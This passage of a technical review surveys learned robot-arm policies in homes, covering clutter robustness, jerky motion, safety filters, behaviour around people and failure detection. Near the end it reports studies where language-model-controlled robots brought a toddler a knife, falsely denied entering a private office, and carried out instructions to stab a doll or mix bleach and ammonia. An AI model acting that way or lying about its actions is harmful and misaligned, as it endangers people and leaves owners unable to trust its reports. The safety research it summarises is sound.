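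Chavan and colleagues paste pictures of distractors into the training recordings and train part of the network to focus on the object during the grasp and on the container during placement. They also give the policy a cropped picture of whichever of the two currently matters. In simulation, pasting alone raised success in mixed clutter from 14.0% to 64.0%, and all three measures together reached 88.5%. In a separate cup-picking test, replacing the crop with a picture of the wrong cup raised the share of wrong choices from at most 1% to between 35% and 91%, so an incorrect crop can easily lead the arm to the wrong object.

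Chen and colleagues use de Haan and colleagues' method of trial runs to find which of ACT's image features to ignore, but they don't first separate the image into distinct factors, as the original method does.

| Remedy | Test | Before | After | What a home would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask everything except the relevant objects | Vo and colleagues, real arm, seven distractors | Under 10% | About 80% | Extra graphics processors, and 0.78 seconds of computing per chunk instead of 0.15 |
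| Tint the owner's item | Lee and colleagues, real arm, two look-alikes | 30% | 80% | About five photos of each item |
| Pasted distractors, guided attention and a picture of the target | Chavan and colleagues, real arm, mixed clutter | 0 of 40 | 25 of 40 | Retraining, and a person to outline the object and container at the start |
| Search for image features to ignore | Chen and colleagues, simulation, neighbours removed | 23% | 82% | Trial runs with policies that may behave badly |
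| Demonstrations with one to six random distractors | Chen and colleagues, the same test | 23% | 91% | New demonstrations that resemble the home |

The tests differ too much to rank the remedies by their scores. Masking slows the robot less than the computing time suggests. It lengthened a whole attempt from 26 seconds to about 34, or 30 after some optimisation. But the system selects objects in its main camera's view only once, at the start, so it suits a still table better than a kitchen with people in it. It also makes errors when objects stand close together or hide one another. Tinting adds only 0.02 seconds per step, but about half of its failures on the real robot happened because the software marked different cups in different camera views.

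Other methods use extra information from the demonstrator about what matters. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), people attach physical markers to the relevant objects and explain their actions in words. In the paper's example, a cup always stands beside a bowl, so a robot can learn to reach for the spot beside the bowl instead of for the cup. In a user study, robots learned the task better this way than from ordinary demonstrations that took the same amount of time. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) records where the demonstrator looks and trains the network to respond most strongly to those parts of the image. Its improvement over plain behaviour cloning was 179% larger than the next best method's in Atari games and 76% larger in simulated driving, but the paper doesn't test it on a robot arm. Both methods require extra work from the company that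 collects the demonstrations, but the robot needs neither markers nor an eye tracker in the home. People's eyes wander, however, and GABRIL works less well if they settle on irrelevant things.

### Which view the results favour

The shortcut view explains why policies with intact skills applied them to the wrong object, and why editing the images helped even without new movements. The data-gap view can also explain much of this, because Vo's and Chavan's teams trained on uncluttered scenes and tested in clutter. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the kind of variety in the demonstrations matters. When every demonstration had six distractors in random colours and positions, success without distractors was only 34%. It reached 91% when the number of distractors also varied, although no demonstration had a completely clear table.

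Both views imply that random placement should remove a position shortcut, but it barely helped in Emukpere and colleagues' hardest setting. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 changed SmolVLA's score from 2% to 1% and π0.5's from 4% to 6%. The training was probably too short to show whether random placement is enough. The larger set contained about 5 million recorded moments, but 30,000 training updates of 128 samples each cover only 3.8 million. For π0.5, training also updated only the action generator. In *APT*, π0.5 followed 98% of instructions after fine-tuning on randomly varied layouts, so random placement can work, at least in simulation.

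Obstruction supports the engineered-system view. None of the remedies in the table is designed to keep the arm from hitting a pot, and masking may make a collision more likely, since a policy can't steer around something missing from its input. Vo and colleagues leave collision avoidance to future work, and Kim and colleagues suggest planning paths around obstacles. A conventional motion planner could plan such paths from unmasked depth images without identifying the pot, but it would still have to detect that something is there. When the arm and the held object block the view of both cameras, the planner would need a stored map of the counter or another camera.

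## Where erratic motion comes from and whether it can be bounded

A clear path past the pot helps only if the arm follows it. Learned policies sometimes make the arm jerk, reverse direction or swing hard through empty space, even when they have chosen the right object. These motions have different causes, which need different remedies.

### Averaging two good paths

Suppose a jar 12 cm wide stands between the gripper and a mug. In half of the recordings the demonstrator passes 10 cm to the left of the jar's centre, and in the other half, 10 cm to the right. A regression generator must output a single sideways position. Training usually minimises the squared difference from the recordings. Always going left gives an error of 0 in half the recordings and 20² = 400 in the rest, or 200 on average. Going straight ahead gives 10² = 100 every time. Training therefore favours a path through the jar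 that appears in none of the recordings.

An uneven split can still lead to a collision. If 70% of demonstrators go left, the single prediction that minimises squared error is 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 10 = −4 cm, which hits the jar because the jar extends to −6 cm. More recordings in the same proportions would not change this average. Minimising absolute error instead would give −10 cm here, but with an even split, every position between −10 and +10 cm would score equally well. Diffusion and flow-matching generators can in principle avoid the problem by learning both paths and sampling one.

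This was long the standard explanation for why such generators work better. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 28 benchmarks by training the same networks with regression and with flow matching. On artificial data with two valid answers, regression did produce an answer between them. But on the benchmarks, flow matching clearly beat regression on only a handful of tasks, all of which needed high precision. When the flow policies executed the average of 64 sampled movements, which should fail badly if the samples split around an obstacle, success fell only from 97% to 95% at pushing a block and from 80% to 76% at hanging up a tool.

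Pan and colleagues think demonstrations are too sparse to contain conflicting actions for nearly the same situation, but they leave open whether this holds for policies trained on many tasks. A dataset the size of Figure's Index presumably contains far more such conflicts, so averaging between conflicting actions could be a worse problem for household robots than for the benchmarks. *MARS Policy* (2026) takes the middle position that the choice between several valid actions matters only at certain points in a task.

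### Changing paths between chunks

A generator that can sample either path may sample one for the current chunk and the other for the next. In the jar example, the old chunk might place the gripper 6 cm to the left while the new chunk places it 6 cm to the right. At 50 actions per second, the command then jumps 12 cm in 20 milliseconds, or 6 metres per second. The arm can't move that fast, but it will lurch. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) points out that both chunks may be good plans and only the switch between them is bad. The risk is probably highest early in the motion, before the arm's position makes one side the obvious choice.

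An older remedy is temporal ensembling. The policy predicts overlapping chunks of actions, and at each time step the robot executes the average of the actions predicted for that step. This smooths out small disagreements between chunks. But if one chunk puts the gripper at −6 cm and another at +6 cm, the average is 0, and the gripper moves toward the jar again.

In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) found that temporal ensembling did poorly on 12 fast simulated tasks, even with no computing delay. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that averages do little harm. The training data probably explain the difference. The recordings for each of the 12 tasks covered a million time steps and came from six separately trained experts, so similar situations came with different actions much more often than in Pan and colleagues'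 data.

### Movements computed from old images

Slow computation lowers success even when every chunk follows the same path. In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) moved LIBERO's baskets, plates and cabinets at 10 cm per second and delayed the policy's output by 100 milliseconds. Success fell from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% on another.

The target moves only 1 cm in 100 milliseconds, but most actions are computed from images older than that. If the robot executes H actions per chunk and the computation takes L time steps, the average age of the image used for an action is (H − 1)/2 + L steps. With five actions of 50 milliseconds each and a delay of two steps, that is 4 steps, or 200 milliseconds, in which the target moves 2 cm. Starting a new computation as soon as the last one ends lowers the average to (3L − 1)/2 = 2.5 steps, or 1.25 cm, but requires more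 computing. Old images reduced performance most on tasks that needed precision, while pausing to wait reduced it most on tasks that needed continuous motion.

Home robots may face longer delays than this. Agouzoul (2026) estimates in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* that π0 takes 53 milliseconds on an onboard computer and 273 milliseconds on a slow cloud server reached over 4G. At 50 actions per second, these delays last 2 and 13 full time steps.

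### Real-time chunking

Black and colleagues designed real-time chunking to keep the arm moving during the computation without a jump when the computation ends. For example, a chunk might have 16 actions, numbered 0 to 15, with a delay of four steps.

1. While the robot carries out the old chunk, the software starts computing a new one from the latest images. The robot will execute four more old actions before the result is ready.
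2. The software fixes actions 0 to 3 of the new chunk to those four old actions.
3. The old chunk also contains plans for actions 4 to 10. The software pulls the new chunk toward them, with a weight that falls from 0.71 for action 4 to 0.01 for action 10.
4. Actions 11 to 15 lie beyond the end of the old chunk, so the policy generates them freely.
5. When the new chunk is ready, the robot continues from action 4.

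The pull toward the old chunk happens while the generator turns noise into movement. At each refinement step, the software estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old one, and adjusts the next step to reduce the difference. A gripper already passing the jar on the left therefore tends to stay on the left, while the later part of the chunk can still respond to what the cameras show.

Tests of real-time chunking used π0.5 on a two-armed robot doing six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in network cables and making a bed. Some of the 480 trials added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay. With real-time chunking, the rate of progress did not drop as the delay grew. With pauses between chunks, it fell steadily. Temporal ensembling made the arms oscillate so violently under added delay that they triggered the robot's protective stop. Even with the pauses subtracted,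 the robot finished tasks sooner with real-time chunking than with pauses between chunks, which suggests that the smoother motion led to fewer mistakes. Real-time chunking raised the time to compute a chunk from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) removes that extra cost by simulating delays during training, so that the policy learns to continue from a fixed set of actions. It matched the original on real robots and beat it at longer delays in simulation, but it can't use the softer pull of step 3. Agouzoul compared several methods on LIBERO with SmolVLA, using 400 simulated trials for each delay:

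| Method | Success with no delay | Success with a 20-step delay |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the new chunk when it is ready | about 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | about 75% | about 20% |
| Real-time chunking learned in training (delays up to 8 steps) | about 60% | about 25% |
| A small network that corrects every action using the latest image | about 70% | about 58% |

Real-time chunking looks much weaker here than in Black and colleagues' trials. One reason may be that the robot in this test executed all 50 actions of each chunk. The original method needs some overlap between chunks, so at a 20-step delay the robot can execute at most 30. Even so, at long delays, using a new image for every action seems to help more than joining chunks smoothly. *React When You Need To* (2026) has the robot request a new chunk when the scene changes, and *FutureRTC* (2026) uses the old image to predict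 what the camera will see when the movement starts.

### Memorised movements in unfamiliar situations

A policy can move smoothly and still do the wrong thing. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup with one demonstration at each of 30 positions. When they put the cup between those positions, the policy nearly reproduced the movement from one of the closest demonstrations instead of blending them. When they showed the cameras a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy still replayed a recorded grasp, usually the same one or two. In a kitchen, an unfamiliar view could set off a smooth grasp where there is no cup.

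Thirty demonstrations are very few, and He and colleagues expect policies trained on much more data to memorise less. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that memorising can also be useful. They found that flow policies outperform regression largely because they produce plausible movements in unfamiliar situations, even though their predictions on held-out recordings are no more accurate.

Small errors can also add up until a robot drifts into unfamiliar situations, even in a kitchen it knows well. Ross and Bagnell's bound on the accumulated error grows with the square of the task's length and treats each action as either right or wrong. Motor commands are continuous, so a learned policy almost never matches the expert exactly. Nearly every action therefore counts as an error, which makes the bound useless.

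*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) measures how far off each action is instead, and reaches a worse result. It proves that on some tasks the error when the policy runs is at least proportional to 1.05^H times the training error, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. That factor is about 130 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200 steps. The result holds for any learning method that uses only the expert's recordings, provided the resulting policy is smooth, reacts only to the current state, and adds at most a fixed kind of random noise.

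Surprisingly, this applies even to stable systems, in which disturbances die out by themselves. In a simplified version of the argument, suppose an arm's deviation from its path, x, halves at every step if nobody corrects it. A command u makes the next deviation 0.5x + u on one arm and 0.5x − u on another. An expert on the first arm uses u = −0.6x, which leaves −0.1x. The same correction on the second arm gives 0.5x + 0.6x = 1.1x, so the deviation grows by 10% per step. If the expert never strays from the path, the recordings contain no information about which arm the policy will control. In this example a policy could stay safe by never correcting, but in the full proof such a policy would copy the expert badly.

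The theorem describes the worst case, and real arms don't usually move erratically within two seconds. It also doesn't rule out avoiding the exponential growth with action chunks, diffusion policies, or demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long chunks prevent this growth if the robot is stable without the policy's corrections. Arms with a low-level controller that tracks position commands usually meet this condition. For other systems, the paper proposes adding noise to the expert's movements during recording, so that the data include corrections. A humanoid that has to balance is probably one of these other systems, for which, according to Simchowitz and colleagues, no method can avoid exponential growth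 using ordinary demonstrations alone.

### Which motor commands give a failure away

If these causes leave traces in the commands, a program could look for them without access to the network. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, May 2026) examined 450 simulated episodes with three types of policy. All three were small networks, each trained for a single task, rather than the VLAs the title suggests. VQ-BeT, which chooses movements from a learned set of codes, and Diffusion Policy pushed a T-shaped block to a target, while ACT passed a cube between two arms.

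Gupta scored each warning sign by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. A useless sign gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Suppose the robot reverses direction in 30% and 20% of steps in two failed episodes, and in 10%, 15% and 25% of steps in three successful ones. The failed episode has the higher rate in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

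| Warning sign | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the commands reverse direction | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Number of speed-limit violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Reversals predicted failure for every policy. Jerk predicted failure well only for VQ-BeT, whose motion jumps between codes, while Diffusion Policy tended to fail by stalling smoothly. Speed violations barely predicted failure. Diffusion Policy's successful episodes had slightly more of them than its failures, because successful pushes were larger and more decisive.

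A speed limit can't predict a bad movement, but it is still worth having because it reduces the damage. In Gupta's tests, clipping commands to limits learned from demonstrations made no statistically significant difference to success. ACT's success rate did fall from 62% to 56%, but there were only 50 episodes per condition.

The AUROC figures come from 100 episodes for each block-pushing policy and 50 for ACT, and they are based on reversals over a whole episode. A robot that has already dropped the cube may move back and forth over it until time runs out, so some of the reversals could come after the failure. A useful alarm has to work partway through an episode, and detectors that learn from a policy's internal states aim to do this. Checks on commands alone cannot detect when a robot reaches smoothly for the wrong mug.

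### Safety filters

A safety filter doesn't need to predict failure, only to keep the arm out of places it should never be. The usual method starts with a function h that measures how far the robot is from breaking a limit. It is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a constant that an engineer chooses. This is the control barrier condition. The closer the robot gets to the limit, the more slowly it may approach, and at the limit it may not approach at all. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's own.

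For example, a gripper moving straight toward a glass might have to stay at least 5 cm away. At 20 cm from the glass, h = 20 − 5 = 15 cm. If the gripper approaches at speed v, then dh/dt = −v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 2 per second, the limit is 30 cm per second. The filter lowers a commanded speed of 40 cm per second to 30 and leaves a command of 20 unchanged. The limit falls to 10 cm per second at 10 cm from the glass and to zero at 5 cm. The same limit would apply to a jump between two chunks.

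*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AEGIS, which adds a safety filter to an existing vision-language-action (VLA) model without retraining it. A general vision-language model identifies the most dangerous obstacle for the task, a detector finds it in the image, and depth cameras supply its shape. The software encloses the obstacle and the gripper in ellipsoids and keeps the two apart. In 1,600 simulated episodes, AEGIS cut the share of episodes with a collision from 83% to 31%. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the underlying policy, π0.5, no longer knocked over obstacles that then hid the target.

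Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right obstacle and enclosed all of it in an ellipsoid. Collisions still happened when the model named the wrong object or the software underestimated its size. The forearm, which had no ellipsoid, could also hit things.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter that covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks the hazard as it moves. Across six simulated conditions, the filter reduced collisions from 65.6% to 27.3% of episodes and raised collision-free task completion from 29.4% to 50.4%. A small real arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

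This filter updates the hazard's position but leaves its speed out of the condition. Suppose someone slides the glass toward the gripper at 10 cm per second when h = 3 cm. The filter permits an approach of 2 × 3 = 6 cm per second, so the gap closes at 16 cm per second. With the glass's speed included, the condition would be v ≤ 6 − 10 = −4, and the gripper would have to back away at 4 cm per second or faster. Agarwal also reports that when no command satisfies all the constraints, the robot executes the policy's original command. A household robot would need a safer fallback, although stopping wouldn't prevent a collision if the glass kept moving toward the gripper.

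Filtering each command separately can also spoil a well-planned chunk of actions. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) adjusts all the actions in a chunk together, and in a real-world test the arm detoured around a bottle and completed the task.

### Training a policy to avoid harm

The alternative is to train the policy itself to avoid unsafe actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeVLA as maximising task success during training while keeping the expected penalty for unsafe events, such as collisions, under a set limit. *SafeDojo* (2026) does this inside a learned video model that predicts collisions, so the robot doesn't need real ones to learn. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains for the task only in situations that a second network classifies as safe, and for recovery near unsafe ones. Across five benchmarks, it cut the total penalty for unsafe events by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA,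 and raised the success rate by 0.13.

A budget limits only the average, though, so a policy allowed 0.01 collisions per task can still break one glass in every hundred tasks, and nothing blocks the command that breaks it. Hu and colleagues object that trained caution also depends on how well the policy generalises, so it may fail in the same unfamiliar rooms where the policy does. However, training can penalise harms that are hard to express as a distance, and the robot needs no map of the hazards when it works. Training can also be combined with a filter, which has less to correct if the policy rarely heads for the glass.

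### What a filter leaves out

A filter that relies on cameras can't place an ellipsoid around an object they don't see, such as a glass hidden behind the kettle. Enclosing every visible object would prevent some collisions, but the robot has to touch the mug it is fetching, so the system must still decide which objects are hazards.

Distance is also a poor measure of many dangers. A filter that keeps the gripper 5 cm from a bowl of fruit will use the same distance for a hot pan unless someone gives it a different rule. Agarwal's ellipsoids don't cover objects in the gripper, so a knife could stick out beyond the guarded region. The distance condition also doesn't limit how hard the robot presses on something it is supposed to touch, which matters most when that is a person. Some researchers are instead trying to train filters to recognize danger from data. In an example from *How to Train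 Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a learned filter kept a robot from spilling the contents of a bag but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag.

Finally, a filter changes where the arm ends up, and so what the policy must handle next. Hu and colleagues saw π0.5 behave erratically after AEGIS had lifted the arm over an obstacle, because the arm was higher than in almost any demonstration. On the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3% with the filter on, even though collisions became much rarer. They recommend training on such situations. One way would be to run the policy with the filter active and have people demonstrate how to finish the task from wherever the arm ends up, much as DAgger does with a policy's own mistakes.

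## Behaviour around people, children and pets

While a robot reaches for a mug, a person may take it first, hold it out, or lean across the counter, and a toddler or a dog may get under the robot's arm. In many of these cases the robot should stop, wait or change its task.

### What the training recordings would have to contain

A policy trained mostly on scenes without bystanders may behave erratically when it sees a moving body, because the image is unfamiliar. Even if the policy recognises people perfectly, it has no example to imitate if the demonstrator never pauses for a person in the recordings.

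Adding people to the background of demonstrations only makes the sight of them familiar to the policy. If a bystander wanders about while the demonstrator carries on working, the policy learns to carry on working too. *Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025) describes a test in which a person moved freely around two robots, an industrial arm and a soft arm, both running a VLA. This did not affect performance as long as nobody covered or interrupted the workspace. The paper counts this as robustness, which is right for completing the task, but a policy that moves the same way whether or not a person is there isn't taking care around that person.

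Descriptions of robot datasets don't usually report how often people or animals appear in the recordings, or how the robot responded to them. The totals published for π0.5 and Open X-Embodiment, for example, don't show how many recordings include a bystander, a child or an animal. A company could count these recordings by running a person-and-animal detector over its data. Reviewers would then have to label whether the robot paused, moved away or carried on, and the counts of those responses matter more for safety.

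Figure's Index consists of recordings of people, so human bodies are not rare in it. It may also include people stepping round children and waiting for each other while doing chores. Figure's 30-home trials scored tasks with toys, towels and beds but not reactions to bystanders, so they don't show whether the robot learned these behaviours.

### When somebody joins in

*HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tested policies in simulation, with a robot at a table alongside an animated human figure. In each of its 37 tasks, the person shows the robot what to do (for example, by holding out an object), does part of the job, interrupts by picking up something the robot needs, or does unrelated work nearby. Each policy trained on 300 scripted demonstrations per task and then attempted each task 100 times. An attempt counted as a failure if the robot touched the person.

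The researchers also ran two hand-written controllers that were given the position of every object. Only one was also given the person's position and what the person was doing.

| What the person does | Controller that knows about the person | Controller that doesn't | π0 | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows what is wanted | 99% | 38% | 16% | 11% |
| Does part of the job | 99% | 54% | 16% | 4% |
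| Interrupts | 100% | 0% | 9% | 9% |
| Works nearby | 98% | 97% | 31% | 18% |

The controller that had no information about the person succeeded in almost every attempt when the person merely worked nearby. It touched the person in 29.9% of all attempts. Because touching counts as failure, at most 3% of the nearby-work attempts can have included a touch, so the rate in the other three conditions must have been about 40%. In this simulation, a competent robot that ignored people was dangerous mainly when people handled the same objects as the robot. The learned policies failed most of the nearby-work trials, even though these were easier.

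Unfamiliar images probably explain part of that. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained ACT on each task without people. It succeeded 42% of the time when alone, 14% with someone working nearby and 5% when interrupted. Training it on the same number of demonstrations with people present raised the last two figures to 19% and 8%. The scripted demonstrations all succeeded despite the interruption, so they must have included some way of waiting or working round it. Showing the policy how to respond therefore helped, but 300 examples per task weren't nearly enough. The tasks were hard for ACT even without a person, which limits how much data about people could help.

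A test on a real arm gave a similar result. ACT, trained only on simulated data, had to empty a bin, with 30 trials in each condition:

- Alone, it succeeded in 40% of trials.
- When a person did part of the job, it succeeded in 13%, or 33% after training on demonstrations that included such help.
- When a person inspected or held an object it needed, it never succeeded, with or without matching demonstrations.

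The policies that completed more tasks were not consistently safer. π0 had the highest overall success rate, 19%, and touched the person in 20.7% of attempts. ACT succeeded half as often and touched the person in 10.2%. SmolVLA had the lowest success rate, 6%, and the highest contact rate, 21.4%. A home robot's success rate is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe to stand beside. *SafeStage* (2026), another simulated test, separately counts runs in which a policy reaches its goal but breaks a safety requirement, which an ordinary success rate would count as successes.

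In a handover, the robot has to come close to a person deliberately. *Learning human-to-robot handovers through 3D scene reconstruction* (2025) trains a policy on images in which software has removed everything except the hand and the object it holds. The robot places its gripper at least 10 cm from the person before the final grasp. The paper also reports a safety rate, the share of successful grasps that don't harm the hand. This rate excludes failed grasps, even though a gripper that misses the object may well close on a finger.

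### Children and animals

None of these experiments involved a live child or animal. The animated people in *HARP-Bench* follow a script, with movements recorded from professional actors and motion-capture subjects. *LIBERO-Safety* uses a simulated human hand that can move during the task. A toddler may grab the gripper, fall against the robot or sit down behind it, and a dog may try to snatch what the robot is carrying.

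Researchers have good reason not to test with real children when a policy touches a person in one attempt out of five. *HazardArena* (2026) reduced the risk of giving π0 unsafe instructions on a real arm by using a soft mannequin as the baby, an unlit cigarette and an unplugged power strip. A supervisor watched every trial with an emergency stop within reach. Researchers can use a mannequin lying on a table to test whether a policy treats a baby differently from a cushion. To test how a policy reacts to a child who runs in, they would need a soft dummy that moves at a child's speed, and for pets a smaller one near the floor.

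### Judgement in a general model

A general vision-language model already has relevant knowledge, such as that toddlers shouldn't have knives, so using one to choose a robot's actions might supply the judgement that robot recordings lack. Anthropic tested this in December 2026 in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues), which put five Claude models through six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot.

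In text conversations, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. When they controlled the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much worse. Haiku 5.5, a small model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1, a much larger model, denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenes to bring out failures, so the 30% figure is not an estimate of how often a robot would bring a toddler a knife in a real home. The study tested general models steering a robot, not VLAs.

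The difference between the two formats is the important result. A written scenario mentions the toddler, but a robot's camera may show a small figure at the edge of the picture, which the model has to detect and connect with the request before any knowledge about knives is useful. If missed perception is the main cause, more safety training on text will do little to protect the toddler. The false denials also mean that a parent who asks the robot what it gave the child may get a wrong answer, so the robot should keep a log of its movements that the model can't edit.

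Robocurve's RoboHarm test, published in September 2026, examined how policies controlling real robot arms responded to openly dangerous requests. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that three policies each received five instructions, 20 times per instruction, for 300 trials. Two were general models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which sent commands to a pair of arms. The third was MolmoAct2, a VLA from the research institute Ai2. Fable gave 20 explicit safety refusals, Astra gave two and MolmoAct2 gave none.

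| Scene | Astra completed, of 20 | Fable completed, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Knife, bread and a baby doll | 17 | 0 |
| Compressed-air can and a burner | 12 | 16 |
| Screwdriver and a toaster | 7 | 6 |
| Power bank and a pot of water | 14 | 8 |
| Containers labelled bleach and ammonia | 10 | 4 |

Fable refused every time in the doll scene and never in the others. The instructions often left the danger unstated. For example, the doll instruction was to stab the thing that was not the bread, and the chemical instruction was to pour both containers into one cup. A model that recognises violence against a baby-like figure can therefore still miss a chemical or electrical danger, which could also harm a child.

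MolmoAct2 completed only six of its 100 tasks, but it was no more cautious than the others. It cannot refuse in words, and much of its poor score came from being unable to do what it was told. A more skilful VLA with the same design would probably do more harm.

The 97% in the headline of Downing (2026), *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, is Astra's rate alone; Fable attempted 80%. Robocurve used one wording for each of the five instructions, so the 300 trials don't show how the policies respond to dangerous requests in general. The records also don't establish whether every appliance had power or what the containers held. Every request in the test was harmful, so the test doesn't cover reasonable requests that become dangerous through the robot's actions, such as when a parent asks for a knife to cut bread and the robot hands it to the child.

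Some researchers add a second model to check the first. *LEASH* (Huang, 2026) tested six recent general models on 92 simulated and 13 physical robot tasks and found generally high rates of harm. It proposes three gates, each of which consults a separate decision model that sees the scene. One gate reviews the task, another reviews each action, and the last reviews any step that can't be undone, such as letting go of a knife. The gates reduced harm for all six models, largely preserved their ability to complete tasks and added little delay. They would help protect the toddler only if the child were visible in the images the checking model receives.

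Lindahl (2025) describes a study of robots run by language models in scenarios such as helping in a kitchen or assisting an older adult at home. The study concluded that such robots need independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine. The Anthropic results suggest that certifiers would have to test the robot itself, because a model that hands over the knife could still pass a written exam.

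### Speed, distance and force

Limits imposed from outside the learned policy don't require the robot to know who is nearby. The best-known limits for robots that work beside people come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industry. The International Organization for Standardization carried its methods into the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main industrial robot standard. The specification allows two approaches that matter here.

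The first keeps the robot far enough away that it can always stop before a person reaches it. In simplified form, the required distance is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed toward the person, T_r the time the system takes to react, T_s the time the robot takes to stop, and B the distance it covers while braking. The full version adds margins for measurement errors. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, it assumes 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk.

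Suppose an arm moves at 0.5 metres per second and stops in 0.2 seconds over 5 cm. With a dedicated sensor that reacts in 0.1 seconds, the protective distance S is 1.6 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.58 metres. Now suppose the robot relies on the policy to notice the person. In *HazardArena*, π0 ran twice a second, so half a second could pass before it took in a new image. S is then 1.6 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 1.42 metres, which is wider than many kitchen aisles. Even the 58 cm needed with a separate sensor would make the robot stop for most of the time that somebody cooks beside it. *HARP-Bench* uses only 10 cm, which Zhou and colleagues say is their own convention and not a protective distance under the specification.

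The other approach lets the robot touch people but limits the force. For a sustained press, the specification allows up to 140 newtons on the hand or chest and 65 on the face. It allows a brief bump to reach twice the limit on the hand or chest, but makes no such allowance for the face or head. It also limits pressure, based on a University of Mainz study that measured the pressure at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain.

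The data behind the contact-force limits cover neither children nor animals. A child's bones and skin differ from an adult's, and a toddler's head is at about the height of an adult's hands, so a bump that the limits allow against an adult's hand could hit a toddler in the face. A manufacturer could set a much lower limit for homes, but holding a 4 kg pot takes about 40 newtons, so the controller would have to tell the pot's weight from pressure on a body.

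Force limits are also designed for fairly blunt contact. A force of ten newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, on a knife tip of one square millimetre produces a pressure of 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, more than three times the highest limit in the specification. A robot that carries knives or hot pans near people therefore needs rules about what it is holding as well as how hard it pushes. Limiting the arm's force also doesn't protect people from a humanoid falling over, the hazard that led Brooks to advise staying three metres away.

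Strict limits also cause problems in care work, since a robot that helps someone sit up has to push on them. Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, studied vision-language models that generate forceful movements. Safeguards on the models reduced harmful contact with human body parts, but also reduced helpful contact.

### Which remedy fits which hazard

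More data is the most plausible fix for failures that occur when a person takes the mug before the robot does. The situation is common and easy to stage with adults, and a mistake is usually harmless if the arm is slow and weak. Companies would need to record a demonstrator waiting, giving way and resuming, with enough variety that the policy doesn't learn to wait only in one room or for one person. The failures on the real arm suggest that simulated demonstrations alone won't be enough.

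Collecting data is a poor way to prepare a robot for a child running into its arm, because nobody can stage this with real children and the robot has to react within tenths of a second. A sensor that slows the arm for anything that moves, whether or not the software recognizes it, works for both children and dogs. It will also slow the arm for moving curtains, which is a nuisance but not a danger.

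Speed and force limits do not stop a robot from gently handing a knife to a toddler, because the same movement would be correct with an adult. The robot has to judge who is receiving the object, and the Anthropic study found that judgement unreliable in at least one current model. Until it improves, a household with small children could keep the robot from picking up knives at all, though the robot would then be less help with cooking.

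Most of these measures fail to protect a cat asleep under a duvet. The duvet hides the cat from the camera, the cat doesn't move, and a robot making the bed has to pull and press on the cloth. A low force limit would reduce the harm, but the standards contain no figure for how hard a robot may press on a cat.

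## Can a policy tell that it is about to fail, and ask for help?

A robot that can't see the cat under the duvet could still avoid hurting it by detecting that the cloth is resisting more than usual and asking someone to look. A learned policy doesn't do this by itself, because it outputs movements without estimating whether they will work.

### Why a policy always moves

No type of action generator has an output for "I don't know". A token generator assigns probabilities to its movement codes, but these must add up to 1, so some code is always the most probable, however strange the scene. Vo and colleagues found that fine-tuning VLAs only to predict actions encourages "almost unconditional grasping behavior", even with a single object on the table. This may be why a gripper can close on the spot where a bottle used to stand.

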